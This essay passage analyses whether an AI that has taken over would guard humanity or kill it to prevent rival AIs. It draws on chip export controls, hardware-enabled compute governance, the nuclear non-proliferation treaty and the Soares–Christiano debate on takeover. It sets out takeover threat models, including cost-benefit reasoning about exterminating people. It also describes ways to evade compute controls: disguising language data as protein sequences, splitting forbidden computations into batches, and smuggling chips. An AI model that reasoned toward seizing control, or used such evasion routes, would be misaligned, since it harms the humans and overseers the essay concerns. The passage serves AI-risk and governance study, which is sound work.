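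The drafters think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but less so after a delay. They would lift the restrictions once researchers had learned to make superintelligence safe, perhaps after decades. For the reasons in the table, keeping the restrictions in place until then is much easier than keeping them for as long as an AI rules.

### Chip controls on China

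The best real-world evidence on keeping compute from a rich society comes from American export controls. The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China to stay ahead in AI (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). That aim is much more modest than a ruling AI's would be. The controls can succeed by keeping China a year or two behind, but a selective ban fails if anyone builds a single rival AI.

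Smugglers have gotten many chips past the export controls. CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. Trade records also suggest smuggling, because China's and Malaysia's figures differ by much more than two countries' figures usually do. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

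Leakage on this scale would be a disaster for a ruling AI. The median estimate is only about 3% of the world's AI chips, but one group that held all 660,000 and ran them at half speed could do the 10²⁷ operations of the earlier example in about five weeks. Many companies share the smuggled chips, which makes this harder. Traders could also divert chips that other countries were able to buy legally, an advantage that people under a worldwide ban would lack.

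Chinese companies have also rented computers abroad, which involves no smuggling. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that rented chips could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*). On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

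Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold for a large amount in the department's unit of chip performance, and it works out at about 760 H100s. MIRI's limit for an unmonitored cluster is nearly fifty times lower. Running at half speed, 760 H100s could do more than 10²⁵ operations in a year, so the rule still leaves room to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. Mint's *Nvidia chip row* notes that the rule also exempts systems that recommend products and posts on shopping sites and social media. The rule is a small selective ban, and its weakness is that an exempt data centre may contain the same chips as a forbidden one.

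The rule had an immediate effect. Martin Lau, president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that everyone in China had less advanced compute to work with and that his company's next models would probably be late. But losing the best chips has not made China poor. In the same week, Tencent's competitor Alibaba launched a new flagship model and reported that revenue from AI and cloud computing had risen 53% in a year. This is only mild evidence that people can prosper under a ban, because China still had a great many chips.

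China is also learning to make its own AI chips. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 in 2024, while China legally imported about a million Nvidia GPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Lau expects all Chinese companies to depend on domestic chips in the long run. Export controls may speed this up by giving Huawei a protected home market, which The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* calls the strongest argument against them. A ruling AI with power over the whole world could avoid this problem by supervising Huawei's factories too. If it controlled only part of the world, its restrictions would push the rest to make their own chips.

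American policy on chip exports has changed direction more than once, partly because the United States profits from the sales. Around the start of 2026, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, in return for 25% of the revenue. Officials approved sales of more than 400,000 of these chips to three Chinese companies, according to anonymous sources cited in Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*. Another approved buyer's address turned out to be an empty building. By July few of the chips had arrived. A senior official called the exports "minimal" in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), and by November Nvidia had stopped shipping the H200 to China. An AI that banned chips for its own safety would not allow sales in return for a share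 of the revenue.

By early December 2026, Congress was close to tightening the controls. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and another would restrict the machines that Chinese factories need to make their own chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that China had already threatened to retaliate if the United States enforced the November rule.

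The third bill would require exported AI chips to have a way to track their location or keep an inventory of them. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but at the end of November Nvidia announced that it would make some cloud companies outside the United States use software that can locate its processors. MIRI's researchers doubt that such remote checks are enough, because owners may be able to get around them if nobody knows where the chips are. The researchers would send inspectors to the chips until engineers have built tamper-resistant controls into the hardware.

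## How people could stay prosperous without free use of computers

A society that obeyed all of these limits would still depend on computers for most of its wealth. Computers would run its power grids, payments and hospital scanners, and engineers would use them to design almost everything else. This is a problem for a ruling AI because most computers are general-purpose. A computer that can calculate wages can also run any other program, including an AI, if it has enough memory and time.

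Most of the world's processors are too slow to train an advanced AI. The chip in a washing machine does perhaps 10⁸ operations a second. MIRI's draft treaty limits a training run to 10²⁴ operations, which would take that chip about 300 million years. A million such chips would need three centuries even if they could work together perfectly, which their small memories prevent. If better methods cut the number of operations ten-thousandfold, a single chip would still need 30,000 years. A desktop computer from 2000 was only about ten times faster than the washing machine's chip. People could therefore keep most of the computers that daily life depends on. The conflict is over powerful computers, which people use for research, design and film-making as well as AI.

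### Every program except one

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, the science-fiction writer and digital-rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) argues that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except those that somebody dislikes. He thinks computers are like wheels in this respect, since nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. Legislators, he says, tend to think of computers as more like cars, which are still cars after a parliament bans hands-free phones from them. They see spreadsheets and games as features that the maker could leave out.

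The closest anyone has come, he argues, is a complete computer with spyware on it. A games console's hardware can run any program, but hidden software stops the owner from installing her own programs or ending ones she doesn't want. Sony once put such software on six million music CDs. It blocked attempts to read the songs and hid itself by making the computer show a false list of running programs. Nintendo's 3DS console checked whether anyone had altered its built-in software, and disabled itself if they had.

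Doctorow's evidence that these methods fail comes from copy protection. A company that encrypts a film has to give viewers a program that unlocks it, then stop them from finding the key inside the program and stop anyone who finds it from telling others. Once one expert breaks the lock, everyone else can download the result. Governments made all of this illegal after a treaty in 1996, but copying kept getting easier.

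A ruling AI's restrictions on computers would be harder to break than copy protection was. The people who broke copy protection were about as skilled as the people who designed it, but nobody would be as skilled as a superintelligence. Copying a song also takes almost no computing, whereas someone who unlocked one computer would still need many more to train a rival AI. And Doctorow doesn't deny that spyware can restrict people. He objects to what it does to them, and wants to be able to inspect and stop any program in the hearing aid he expects to need one day. In a talk the next year, summarised in *the coming civil war over general purpose computers* (2012), he accepted that the computers in aircraft and pacemakers have to be trustworthy. That raises the question of who decides when a program may overrule its user, and a ruling AI would have given itself that power.

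A circuit that only decodes video cannot do anything else, so Doctorow overstates the case when he calls the general-purpose nature of computers "an iron law of nature" in the announcement of another talk, *Dead canary in the coalmine*. Manufacturers put general-purpose chips in simple appliances mainly because one design then serves thousands of products, and because they can correct mistakes by changing the software. A superintelligence could instead design a separate circuit for every product. This would work for washing machines but not for scientists and engineers, who need to run programs that nobody has written yet.

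### What Rice's theorem adds

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs behave in a particular way and others don't, no program can correctly tell in every case whether a given program will.

Rice's theorem implies that no checker, however intelligent, could correctly determine for every program whether it will ever train an AI. For example, a program could search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and start training an AI if it finds such a number. Mathematicians have wondered since 1742 whether one exists, so the checker would have to solve a famous open problem to judge this program. A superintelligence might solve that problem, but there is an endless supply of similar programs.

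The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but an enforcer can still use a cautious one that sometimes rejects innocent work. It can refuse every program it doesn't understand, or accept only programs written in a restricted form that makes them easy to check. It can also let a program run, count the operations, and stop it at a limit, which requires no prediction. The programmer's search would then run harmlessly for years, and the enforcer would have to act only if the training began. How much innocent work people would lose depends on who owns the machines and what the machines can do.

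### Results without the machines

The ruling AI could keep all the powerful computers and give people only the results of its computations. This would work well for weather forecasts, because farmers want to know whether it will rain, and few want to run the simulation themselves.

A hospital team looking for a drug against resistant tuberculosis would lose more. It could send the AI patient records and samples of the bacterium, and get back a molecule, a recipe and a dose. The team could still find out whether the answer was right by testing the drug on patients, and it would probably have a cure years sooner than it could have found one alone. However, it could not use heavy computing to follow up a hunch that the AI thought unpromising, and if the AI said that no safe drug existed, the team would have little way to check. After a generation or two, few people would know how to look for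 a drug.

The arrangement can fail if somebody asks for a forbidden result in harmless-looking pieces. Training an AI consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and so does simulating a bridge. A customer could submit the multiplications one batch at a time and combine the answers at home. To prevent this, the superintelligence would have to limit how much each customer could ask for, or understand what each was trying to do. Answers that teach people something would be harder to deal with. A full explanation of how the brain learns would help neurologists treat dementia, but it might also help somebody design a rival AI.

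### Locked machines

People could instead own powerful computers built to block certain work. Researchers are already trying to design such chips, so that companies and countries can prove to each other that they are keeping an agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British government research agency ARIA, introduces one such design, called flexHEG.

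Each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), this processor would monitor every instruction and data transfer. It could count operations, limit the size of the dataset, check the type of model, or require a licence before a run. People could evade a limit on single chips by dividing the work among thousands of them, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a way to count the operations of many chips training one model together.

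The tuberculosis team would be much freer with such machines. It could simulate how thousands of molecules bind to the bacterium's proteins, in any way it liked, without telling anybody. It would need permission only to train a large model, and MIRI's draft treaty would allow permission for medical work. But the chip would have to verify that the work was medical. Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, which biologists write as letters. Somebody could use a simple code to turn ordinary books into strings of those letters and then train a "protein model" that was really a language model. A supervisor that checked only the format of the data would let this through. One that compared the strings with real proteins would probably catch it, but might also stop a biologist working on artificial proteins unlike any in nature.

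In 2025 these hardware controls were still a concept. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that ordinary computers already use many of the necessary parts, but that the controls will work only if those parts can withstand attack, which needs more research. The parts also must not slow down legitimate work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that the full controls will go mainly into new chips, while existing chips will run for years with weak guarantees or none. It therefore treats the controls as one layer of defence among several. A ruling AI could collect the old chips or wait for them to wear out, and it could test the controls against an attacker as clever as itself before releasing them.

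Human designers want the system to be open for anyone to inspect, and to prove that its owner is obeying the rules without revealing the owner's secrets. It would still work without either protection. They also want to be able to update the rules as technology changes, which a ban lasting decades would certainly require, but this means an owner can never be sure what her machine will let her do next year.

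### Machines that make only approved goods

A rich society also needs physical goods, and some of these could come from machines that people own but cannot use freely. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, molecule-sized machines that could put molecules together into almost any product, including more assemblers. These could make people very rich, but anyone who owned one could also make weapons. Drexler therefore proposed limited assemblers, which could make only certain products and could not make unlimited assemblers.

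Ralph Merkle, another pioneer of the field, had a design that would suit a ban on AI even better. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes how one large computer works out every movement and broadcasts simple instructions, such as moving an arm by a nanometre, to builders that have no computer of their own. If the ruling AI owned the large computer, a household could have a machine that made shoes, medicines and spare parts but worked only when it received the computer's instructions.

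People might lose little under such limits. According to an essay in the Foresight Institute's *limited expensive nanofactories*, molecular factories will become as common as laser printers and will make "almost anything" except programmable equipment of their own kind, because simple, specialised machinery is cheaper and faster. But according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, computers are the product that molecular manufacturing would improve most clearly, and under a ban people would have to give them up or accept them only in a locked form.

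With one of these machines, the tuberculosis team could make an approved drug on a bench in any village. The machine would not help the team discover the drug, and the team would have to ask for approval to make any new molecule it designed. An AI that only wanted to prevent a rival AI would have no reason to refuse most medicines. It would be much more careful about precise lenses and motors, and about the light-sensitive chemicals that manufacturers use to etch chips. A determined group could combine approved parts into something the AI had not approved, and could make the missing parts if it still had ordinary lathes and furnaces.

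Drexler also described a sealed laboratory about the size of a thumb, in which anybody could build and test molecular devices, and from which only information could escape. Such a laboratory would let people study dangerous machines and germs safely, but it could do almost nothing to contain a rival AI, which consists of information and so could escape.

Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemists Richard Smalley and George Whitesides were particularly critical of the idea. Drexler complains that molecular manufacturing became a taboo subject in the United States for a decade because people had misread his book. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper answering the fear that self-copying machines would run out of control, as the institute announced in *drexler calms fears of runaway replicators* (2004). Limiting what a machine can make doesn't depend on who is right about the chemistry,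 though, because a factory of ordinary robots could also work from a fixed list of products.

### The nuclear bargain

Governments have already tried to share the benefits of a dangerous technology with countries that promise not to make weapons from it. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five states as nuclear powers because they had exploded a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to make or acquire one. In return, Article IV confirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits every member to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) publishes the full text on its page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

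The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on inspection. States without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes, and other members may sell them such material only if the IAEA can check it. The treaty also requires that inspections avoid hampering a country's economic or technological development. A ruling AI would need to make the same promise if it wanted people to stay prosperous.

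Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a close precedent for giving people the results of a technology without the technology itself. In the 1960s, engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. The treaty promises members without nuclear weapons the benefits of such explosions at a low price, with no charge for research and development, so that they would not need their own bombs. Nuclear explosions never became a common engineering tool, so nobody found out how well the promise would have worked.

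Most states have kept to the bargain. *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), a summary of the treaty, counts 188 members without North Korea, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But most of the 188 probably never wanted a bomb much, so the treaty isn't the only reason. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India's first nuclear explosive, tested in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

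Any member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. In 1994 it had agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The United States and its partners stopped the oil in late 2002, after accusing North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. Within about two months, North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving. It tested a bomb in 2006.

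Iran has remained a member, but inspectors can no longer tell whether it is keeping its promise. After Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, Iran did not let inspectors return to the bombed sites. The day before the bombing started, it had told the IAEA about another plant, at Isfahan. CNA's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency still doesn't know exactly where that plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* (2026), and in November 2026 the IAEA could not rule out that some of Iran's declared material had gone to other uses. Iran replied that inspections could not resume while the American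 president was threatening to attack again. That month the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses Iran's supreme leader, asked the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026) reports. Iran still officially denies wanting a bomb.

### Why fuel is safer to share than a fuel factory

Dual-use technology is hard to share safely when the peaceful use takes people most of the way to the weapon. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope that bombs need, power stations usually use fuel at 3 to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. Most of the work of enrichment comes early, when the plant has to remove a huge amount of unwanted material. On the standard measure of separation work, enriching uranium to 4.5% takes about three quarters of the effort needed to reach 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes about 98%.

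A country that buys its nuclear fuel gets the electricity without this capability. Iran's power station at Bushehr runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed* (2026). Inspectors could visit it in September 2026, although Iran kept them out of its other key facilities. Reactors turn some of the fuel into plutonium, so somebody has to guard the used fuel or take it back, but bought fuel is still much easier to monitor than an enrichment plant.

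The nuclear case therefore favours handing over results, or machines with narrow uses, instead of the general capability. It also suggests why people may not accept this. Iran has long insisted on enriching its own uranium, partly on the grounds that it can't trust foreigners to keep supplying fuel. Since the same plants would bring it close to a bomb, outsiders can't be sure how much that argument matters to the government. But the argument is reasonable even for a country that wants only electricity, and people under a selective ban could make the same one about computing.

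Computers would be harder to share safely than uranium in at least one way. A country has to process reactor fuel further to make a bomb, which takes time and equipment. A powerful computer can switch from predicting the weather to training a rival AI the same day with no physical change, so the enforcer would get almost no warning unless the machine were locked or guarded.

### How much would stay in human hands

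People could go on farming, building, teaching, nursing and running most factories with weak computers and fixed circuits. Much of science would also survive. Researchers discovered penicillin and the structure of DNA with little or no help from computers, and people could still prove theorems and study birds without permission. Most of the losses would be in fields that need heavy computing, such as climate science, drug design and parts of physics. People could do most of this work themselves on locked machines. If the AI supplied only results, people could still choose the questions and test the answers, but the AI would do most of the work in between.

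Some of this loss would come from living alongside a superintelligence, even if it banned nothing. If an AI can find a tuberculosis drug in an afternoon and is willing to share it, few hospitals will pay a human team to search for ten years. The ban also restricts people who want to search anyway, and it prevents anyone from building an independent industry as a backup in case the AI stops helping.

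A supplier can stop supplying. The United States had contracted to fuel India's Tarapur power station, but ended its deliveries in the early 1980s because India would not accept inspections of all its nuclear sites. The station kept running because France took over the supply. If a single ruling AI made all the powerful computers, there would be no other supplier to turn to. The AI could let the licences on locked machines expire, or stop broadcasting instructions to the household factories. A society that got its food and medicine this way could become deindustrialized within days, without the AI destroying any buildings. Supplies could also stop if an AI that meant no harm broke down or turned its attention elsewhere.

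People would be much safer if they made the essentials themselves and took only luxuries and the hardest discoveries from the AI. This is quite feasible, because factories were making ammonia and insulin, and cities were chlorinating their water, before electronic computers existed. Such human-run plants would give nobody a useful start on building a rival AI. An AI nanny of Goertzel's kind could have instructions to leave them alone and to keep large stocks of everything else. An AI that ruled for its own safety might prefer to control the food as well, since threatening to cut it off would be an easy way to make people obey. But North Korea's departure from the treaty suggests that such a threat can backfire, because people who fear losing their supply have a strong reason to build what the supplier has forbidden.

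## What it costs the AI to police people instead of killing them

An AI that let people keep medicine, locked computers and household factories would have to watch how they used them. Whether it would do so depends partly on how much effort watching people would take compared with killing them.

### Why killing looks easier

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares says an AI could deal with people who might build a second superintelligence by making all its infrastructure strong enough to withstand whatever they built, by monitoring them, or by killing them. He thinks killing is the easiest. The monitoring would have to cover everything and work against people trying to get around it. He asks why an AI would leave such "clever antagonists" alive.

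Soares adds that an AI already capturing the sun's light could gain more energy by burning plants and animals. He says from memory, in a figure he did not recheck, that the living matter on a square metre of ground holds about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight provides in a day. But even if the whole Earth were that rich in life, the fuel would equal less than a thousandth of a second of the sun's output, so the threat of rivals would give the AI a much stronger reason to kill people than the fuel would.

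His post is about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all. Such an AI would have reason to kill them if doing so saved any resources. Soares repeated this several times in the comments, with some exasperation, and said he wasn't claiming high confidence that humanity would get no future at all. He granted that a few people might end up on a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo.

### A billionth of everything

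Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on the argument. He guessed that killing humans would gain the AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mostly by saving time. Building factories as fast as possible would wreck the climate, so an AI that kept the Earth habitable would have to build more slowly. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

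A month's delay matters so little because the AI has so long to use what it gets. The expansion of space carries distant galaxies out of reach over billions of years. An AI that wanted to use every galaxy it could reach would lose very roughly one part in a hundred billion by starting a month late, which is within Christiano's range.

He also claimed that a moderately advanced civilization could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on security and keep the chance of humans seriously inconveniencing it much lower than one in a billion. He didn't derive either number, and only the spending claim is easy to check.

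If policing people instead of killing them takes so few of the AI's resources, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would matter more than those resources. Christiano thinks an AI could easily have such a preference. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and humanity spends far more than that on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist.

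Soares agrees that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it would then make something it liked better. People who set out to preserve nature might also decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and what they preserved might no longer be nature. In the same way, an AI might keep an improved imitation of humanity, which Soares would not count as letting people live.

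Soares and Christiano disagree less than their argument suggests. Soares is right about an AI that doesn't care about humans at all, but Christiano doubts that many AIs would be that indifferent.

### Ten guards for every person

Another commenter in that discussion replied to Soares's point about monitoring that the ruling AI could keep several superintelligent police for every human. The police could also look after people's homes and local machinery, and the AI would only need more copies of robots and AIs it already used elsewhere.

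A similar exchange took place in the comments on Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), a post about how an AI trained with human feedback might take over. One reader doubted that an AI could stop people from building a rival while leaving them room to live the lives they valued. Another replied that it could assign many small police drones to each person and put controls in all computers and robots, and that humans could then live "in style", with tremendous wealth and technology.

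Keeping people alive and guarded would take a tiny fraction of the sun's power. A human body uses about 100 watts. If each of 8 billion people had ten guards that used 100 watts each, the people and guards together would use about 9 × 10¹² watts. The sun puts out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts.

| Use of energy | Watts | Share of the sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion human bodies | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
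| Ten guards for each person | 8 × 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Everything people use energy for today | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

A trillionth of the sun's output would power nearly five hundred such guards per person, so Christiano's claim about spending is reasonable for an AI that uses most of the sun's light.

The 100 watts is a guess. A single H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, and nobody knows how much computing a superintelligent guard would need. Even if each guard used 100 kilowatts, all of them together would use only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the sun's output.

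A newly installed ruling AI, however, would have only the power stations that people had built. Ten guards per person would use more than twice as much electricity as the whole world now generates, so the AI would have to start by guarding chip plants and large data centres, which need far fewer guards. It might never need ten guards each for people whose work is unrelated to AI, such as music teachers.

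Sparing the Earth's sunlight would take much more of the AI's resources than the guards would. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth, it would lose about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could collect, roughly 20,000 times as much as the guards would use. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, and expects Arnault to refuse.

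The gap would also have to follow the Earth around the sun. If the AI left a band open along the whole orbit, it would lose about 4 × 10⁻⁵ of the sun's light, roughly a hundred thousand times more than with a moving gap. It could avoid this by turning each collector aside as the Earth passed.

Yudkowsky's comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI would spare people just because doing so would take few resources. It is weaker against Christiano, who expects the AI to care about people a little, because a billionaire who ignores a stranger's request for $77 may still give millions to something he cares about.

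### When the AI would spare people

The dispute fits into a simple rule. Measure everything as a share of the resources the AI expects to have, and let:

- V be the share it would give up to keep humans alive and well
- K be what it would cost to kill them
- G be what it would cost to guard them
- p be the chance that people under guard build a rival anyway
- L be the share the AI would lose if they did

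The AI spares people if V + K is greater than G + pL.

Suppose V is a billionth, killing people takes almost no resources, and a rival would take everything, so that L is 1. With G at 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, the AI spares people only if p is below about 10⁻⁹. Guards that used a thousand times as much power would lower this limit by only 2%. The decision therefore depends on how reliable the guards are and how much the AI values people, and hardly at all on how much power the guards use.

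For an AI that uses only the sun's energy, the sunlight that reaches the Earth belongs in G too. The table includes it, again with K near zero and L at 1.

| V, the share the AI would give up | Highest chance of a breakout it would accept |
|---|---|
| A trillionth | None, because V does not cover the sunlight |
| A billionth | About 1 in 1.8 billion |
| A millionth | About 1 in a million |
| A thousandth | About 1 in 1,000 |

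An AI in the top row would easily have enough resources to guard people. It would not leave them a sunny planet, but it might let a few live in artificially lit shelters, or run everyone as software, which Redwood Research's notes suggest might take about a trillionth of its resources.

The limits apply to the total risk over the whole ban, so the longer the ban has to last, the lower the acceptable risk in any one year. They also apply to all attempts combined. If a thousand groups tried to build a rival, an AI that valued people at a billionth would need each group's chance of success to be below about one in two trillion.

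V also depends on how the AI cares about people. A reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for itself. It would give up eight million stars to avoid killing eight billion people. If it expected to control a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, V would be 8 × 10⁻⁵, and it could accept a breakout risk of about 1 in 12,500. If it expected a billion such galaxies, V would be only 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the acceptable risk would be a billion times smaller. An AI that puts a fixed value on each life therefore has more reason to kill people the more it stands to lose, unlike an AI that sets aside a fixed share of its resources for them.

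The rule also makes killing look safer than it is, because the AI might miss some people. If there were a one-in-a-billion chance that survivors in a hidden shelter would later build a rival, guarding people with the same failure rate would be no riskier than trying to kill them. The AI should therefore compare the chance of a breakout under guard with the chance of one after an attempted extermination.

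By contrast, if the designers of a commissioned AI succeeded, keeping people alive would be one of its main purposes, so V would be close to 1 and killing everyone would defeat that purpose. The resources the guards needed and their reliability would then affect only how tightly the AI policed people.

### Whether guards could be reliable enough

Ten guards could meet a one-in-a-billion failure rate if their mistakes were independent. Even if each missed a forbidden project one time in ten, all ten would miss it only one time in ten billion. But their mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, because guards copied from one design would share its blind spots, and a trick that fooled one might fool them all. The AI could use several designs, but guards that thought differently from the ruling AI might also be more likely to side with the people they were watching.

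The difficulty of hiding an AI project would help the guards more than their own numbers would. Somebody who wants to build a rival AI has to find collaborators, get chips, power them and run them for weeks or longer, and the guards only have to notice one of these steps. People also can't test ways of hiding the work without risking discovery.

The ruling AI would need strong defences even if there were no humans. One of Soares's readers pointed out that a superintelligence is much better than people at building new superintelligences, so what it builds itself is a greater danger to it than what people build. It might make a successor whose goals differ from its own, or one of its many copies might change over time. Defences that could stop a rebellious superintelligence should usually also stop people with a few hidden computers. If so, sparing people would add little to the danger the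 AI already faced. But its defences would have to work against superintelligent opponents, and nobody can say how well they would.

None of this is enough to estimate p. Christiano's claim that the risk would be much less than one in a billion could well be right for a superintelligence far ahead of people, but a good chance that he is right isn't enough for the argument to work. Suppose the AI valued people at a billionth of its resources and thought there was one chance in a million that its guards had a flaw people would eventually find. It would then kill people, even though the guards would almost certainly have worked.

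### Whether a small rival would matter

One commenter on Cotra's post thought the ruling AI wouldn't need to stop people from building computers, because it would have so much more compute than anyone could get on Earth that it could easily defeat any AI they trained. If so, L in the rule would be so small that the AI could ignore p.

A small AI that found a flaw in a larger AI's software might gain control of its machines, even if the larger AI had a trillion times as much compute. A billion soldiers would consider a hundred soldiers barely a nuisance, but the analogy is doubtful because the hundred can't take command of the billion.

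Nine days later he added that he didn't need to show that the small AI was likely to win, only that the large AI would lose notably more from the remaining threat than from killing everyone. This is correct for an AI that doesn't value people. If the AI does value them, its loss from the threat has to exceed its loss from the killing plus the value of the people, which is harder to show.

As the ruling AI spreads to other stars, it should have less to fear from a rival. Once it held a galaxy of a hundred billion stars, losing the whole solar system to a rival would take only a hundred-billionth of its resources. An AI that valued people at a billionth of its resources could accept that loss even if it was certain to happen, provided it could keep the rival from spreading. It would then need to guard only the way out of the solar system, and people could research AI freely.

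Relying on this has two problems. First, even at close to the speed of light, the AI would need tens of thousands of years to spread across the galaxy, and until then it could lose most of what it had. Second, even a small rival might be able to do enormous damage. The defender of drone police mentioned vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in the state of space itself that would destroy everything it reached. If people could cause something like that, L would stay close to 1 no matter how far the AI had spread, and the AI would want to ban certain physics experiments as well as AI research.

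The ruling AI would therefore have reason to impose a selective ban only while it was strong enough to police people almost perfectly but still had a lot to lose from a rival. If it were weaker, it might not trust its guards to enforce the ban. As its lead grew, its guards would become more reliable and rivals less dangerous, so it might eventually stop needing the ban.

### Weak and hurried AIs

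Christiano thinks killing people is most likely to benefit an AI when it is weak or in conflict with another AI. A weak AI might have no other way to make sure people weren't a danger to it. It might also threaten to kill people unless they gave in, and then carry out the threat. In the rule, p would be high, and G would no longer be tiny because the AI would have so few resources.

But a weak AI would also find killing harder. An attempt to kill everyone could fail and provoke governments into destroying it, so K might be very large. Redwood Research's notes add that sparing people might help the AI keep human allies during the transition, and the AI may depend on human industry for years. A cautious weak AI might therefore take control of the large data centres and leave most people alone until it was stronger. An AI that already expected an attack would have less reason to wait.

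A single ruler would lose almost nothing by starting to claim resources a few days late, but if several AIs were racing for the same resources, those days could decide who gets them. If keeping the Earth habitable delayed an AI by three days and that lost it 1% of everything, the loss would be ten million times as large as a loss of one billionth. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If Soares is right, humans are less likely to die because of such a conflict.

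An impatient AI would have a similar problem even without competitors. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it waited, it would lose about 0.4% of the value of what it wanted by waiting a month. It would slow down for people only if it valued them more than that. According to Redwood Research's notes, impatient AIs are also less likely to try to take over, because some of the reward would lose its value before they got it, and more likely to accept deals from humans.

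An AI might also intend to spare people but never do so. People and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities that differ from the rest of their work, because even an easy task takes up someone's attention. According to the notes, this is possible but unlikely for an AI, since an AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better able to handle small tasks than they are.

### How many people would die

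In the 2025 Redwood Research notes, Ryan Greenblatt estimates expected deaths from a misaligned takeover at 50% of people and the chance of extinction at 25%. He reached these figures by adding up three causes. He counts drastically changing a person without consent as death, but not scanning someone's brain with consent and running it as software.

Greenblatt thinks industrial expansion is the most likely cause of mass human death. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, because of impatience, competition or neglect. Together these give about a 70% chance that a small motive would get people through the expansion. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs would have a much stronger motive, enough to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to keeping people alive, which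 improves the odds a little. His final estimate is a 25% chance that industry would kill a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

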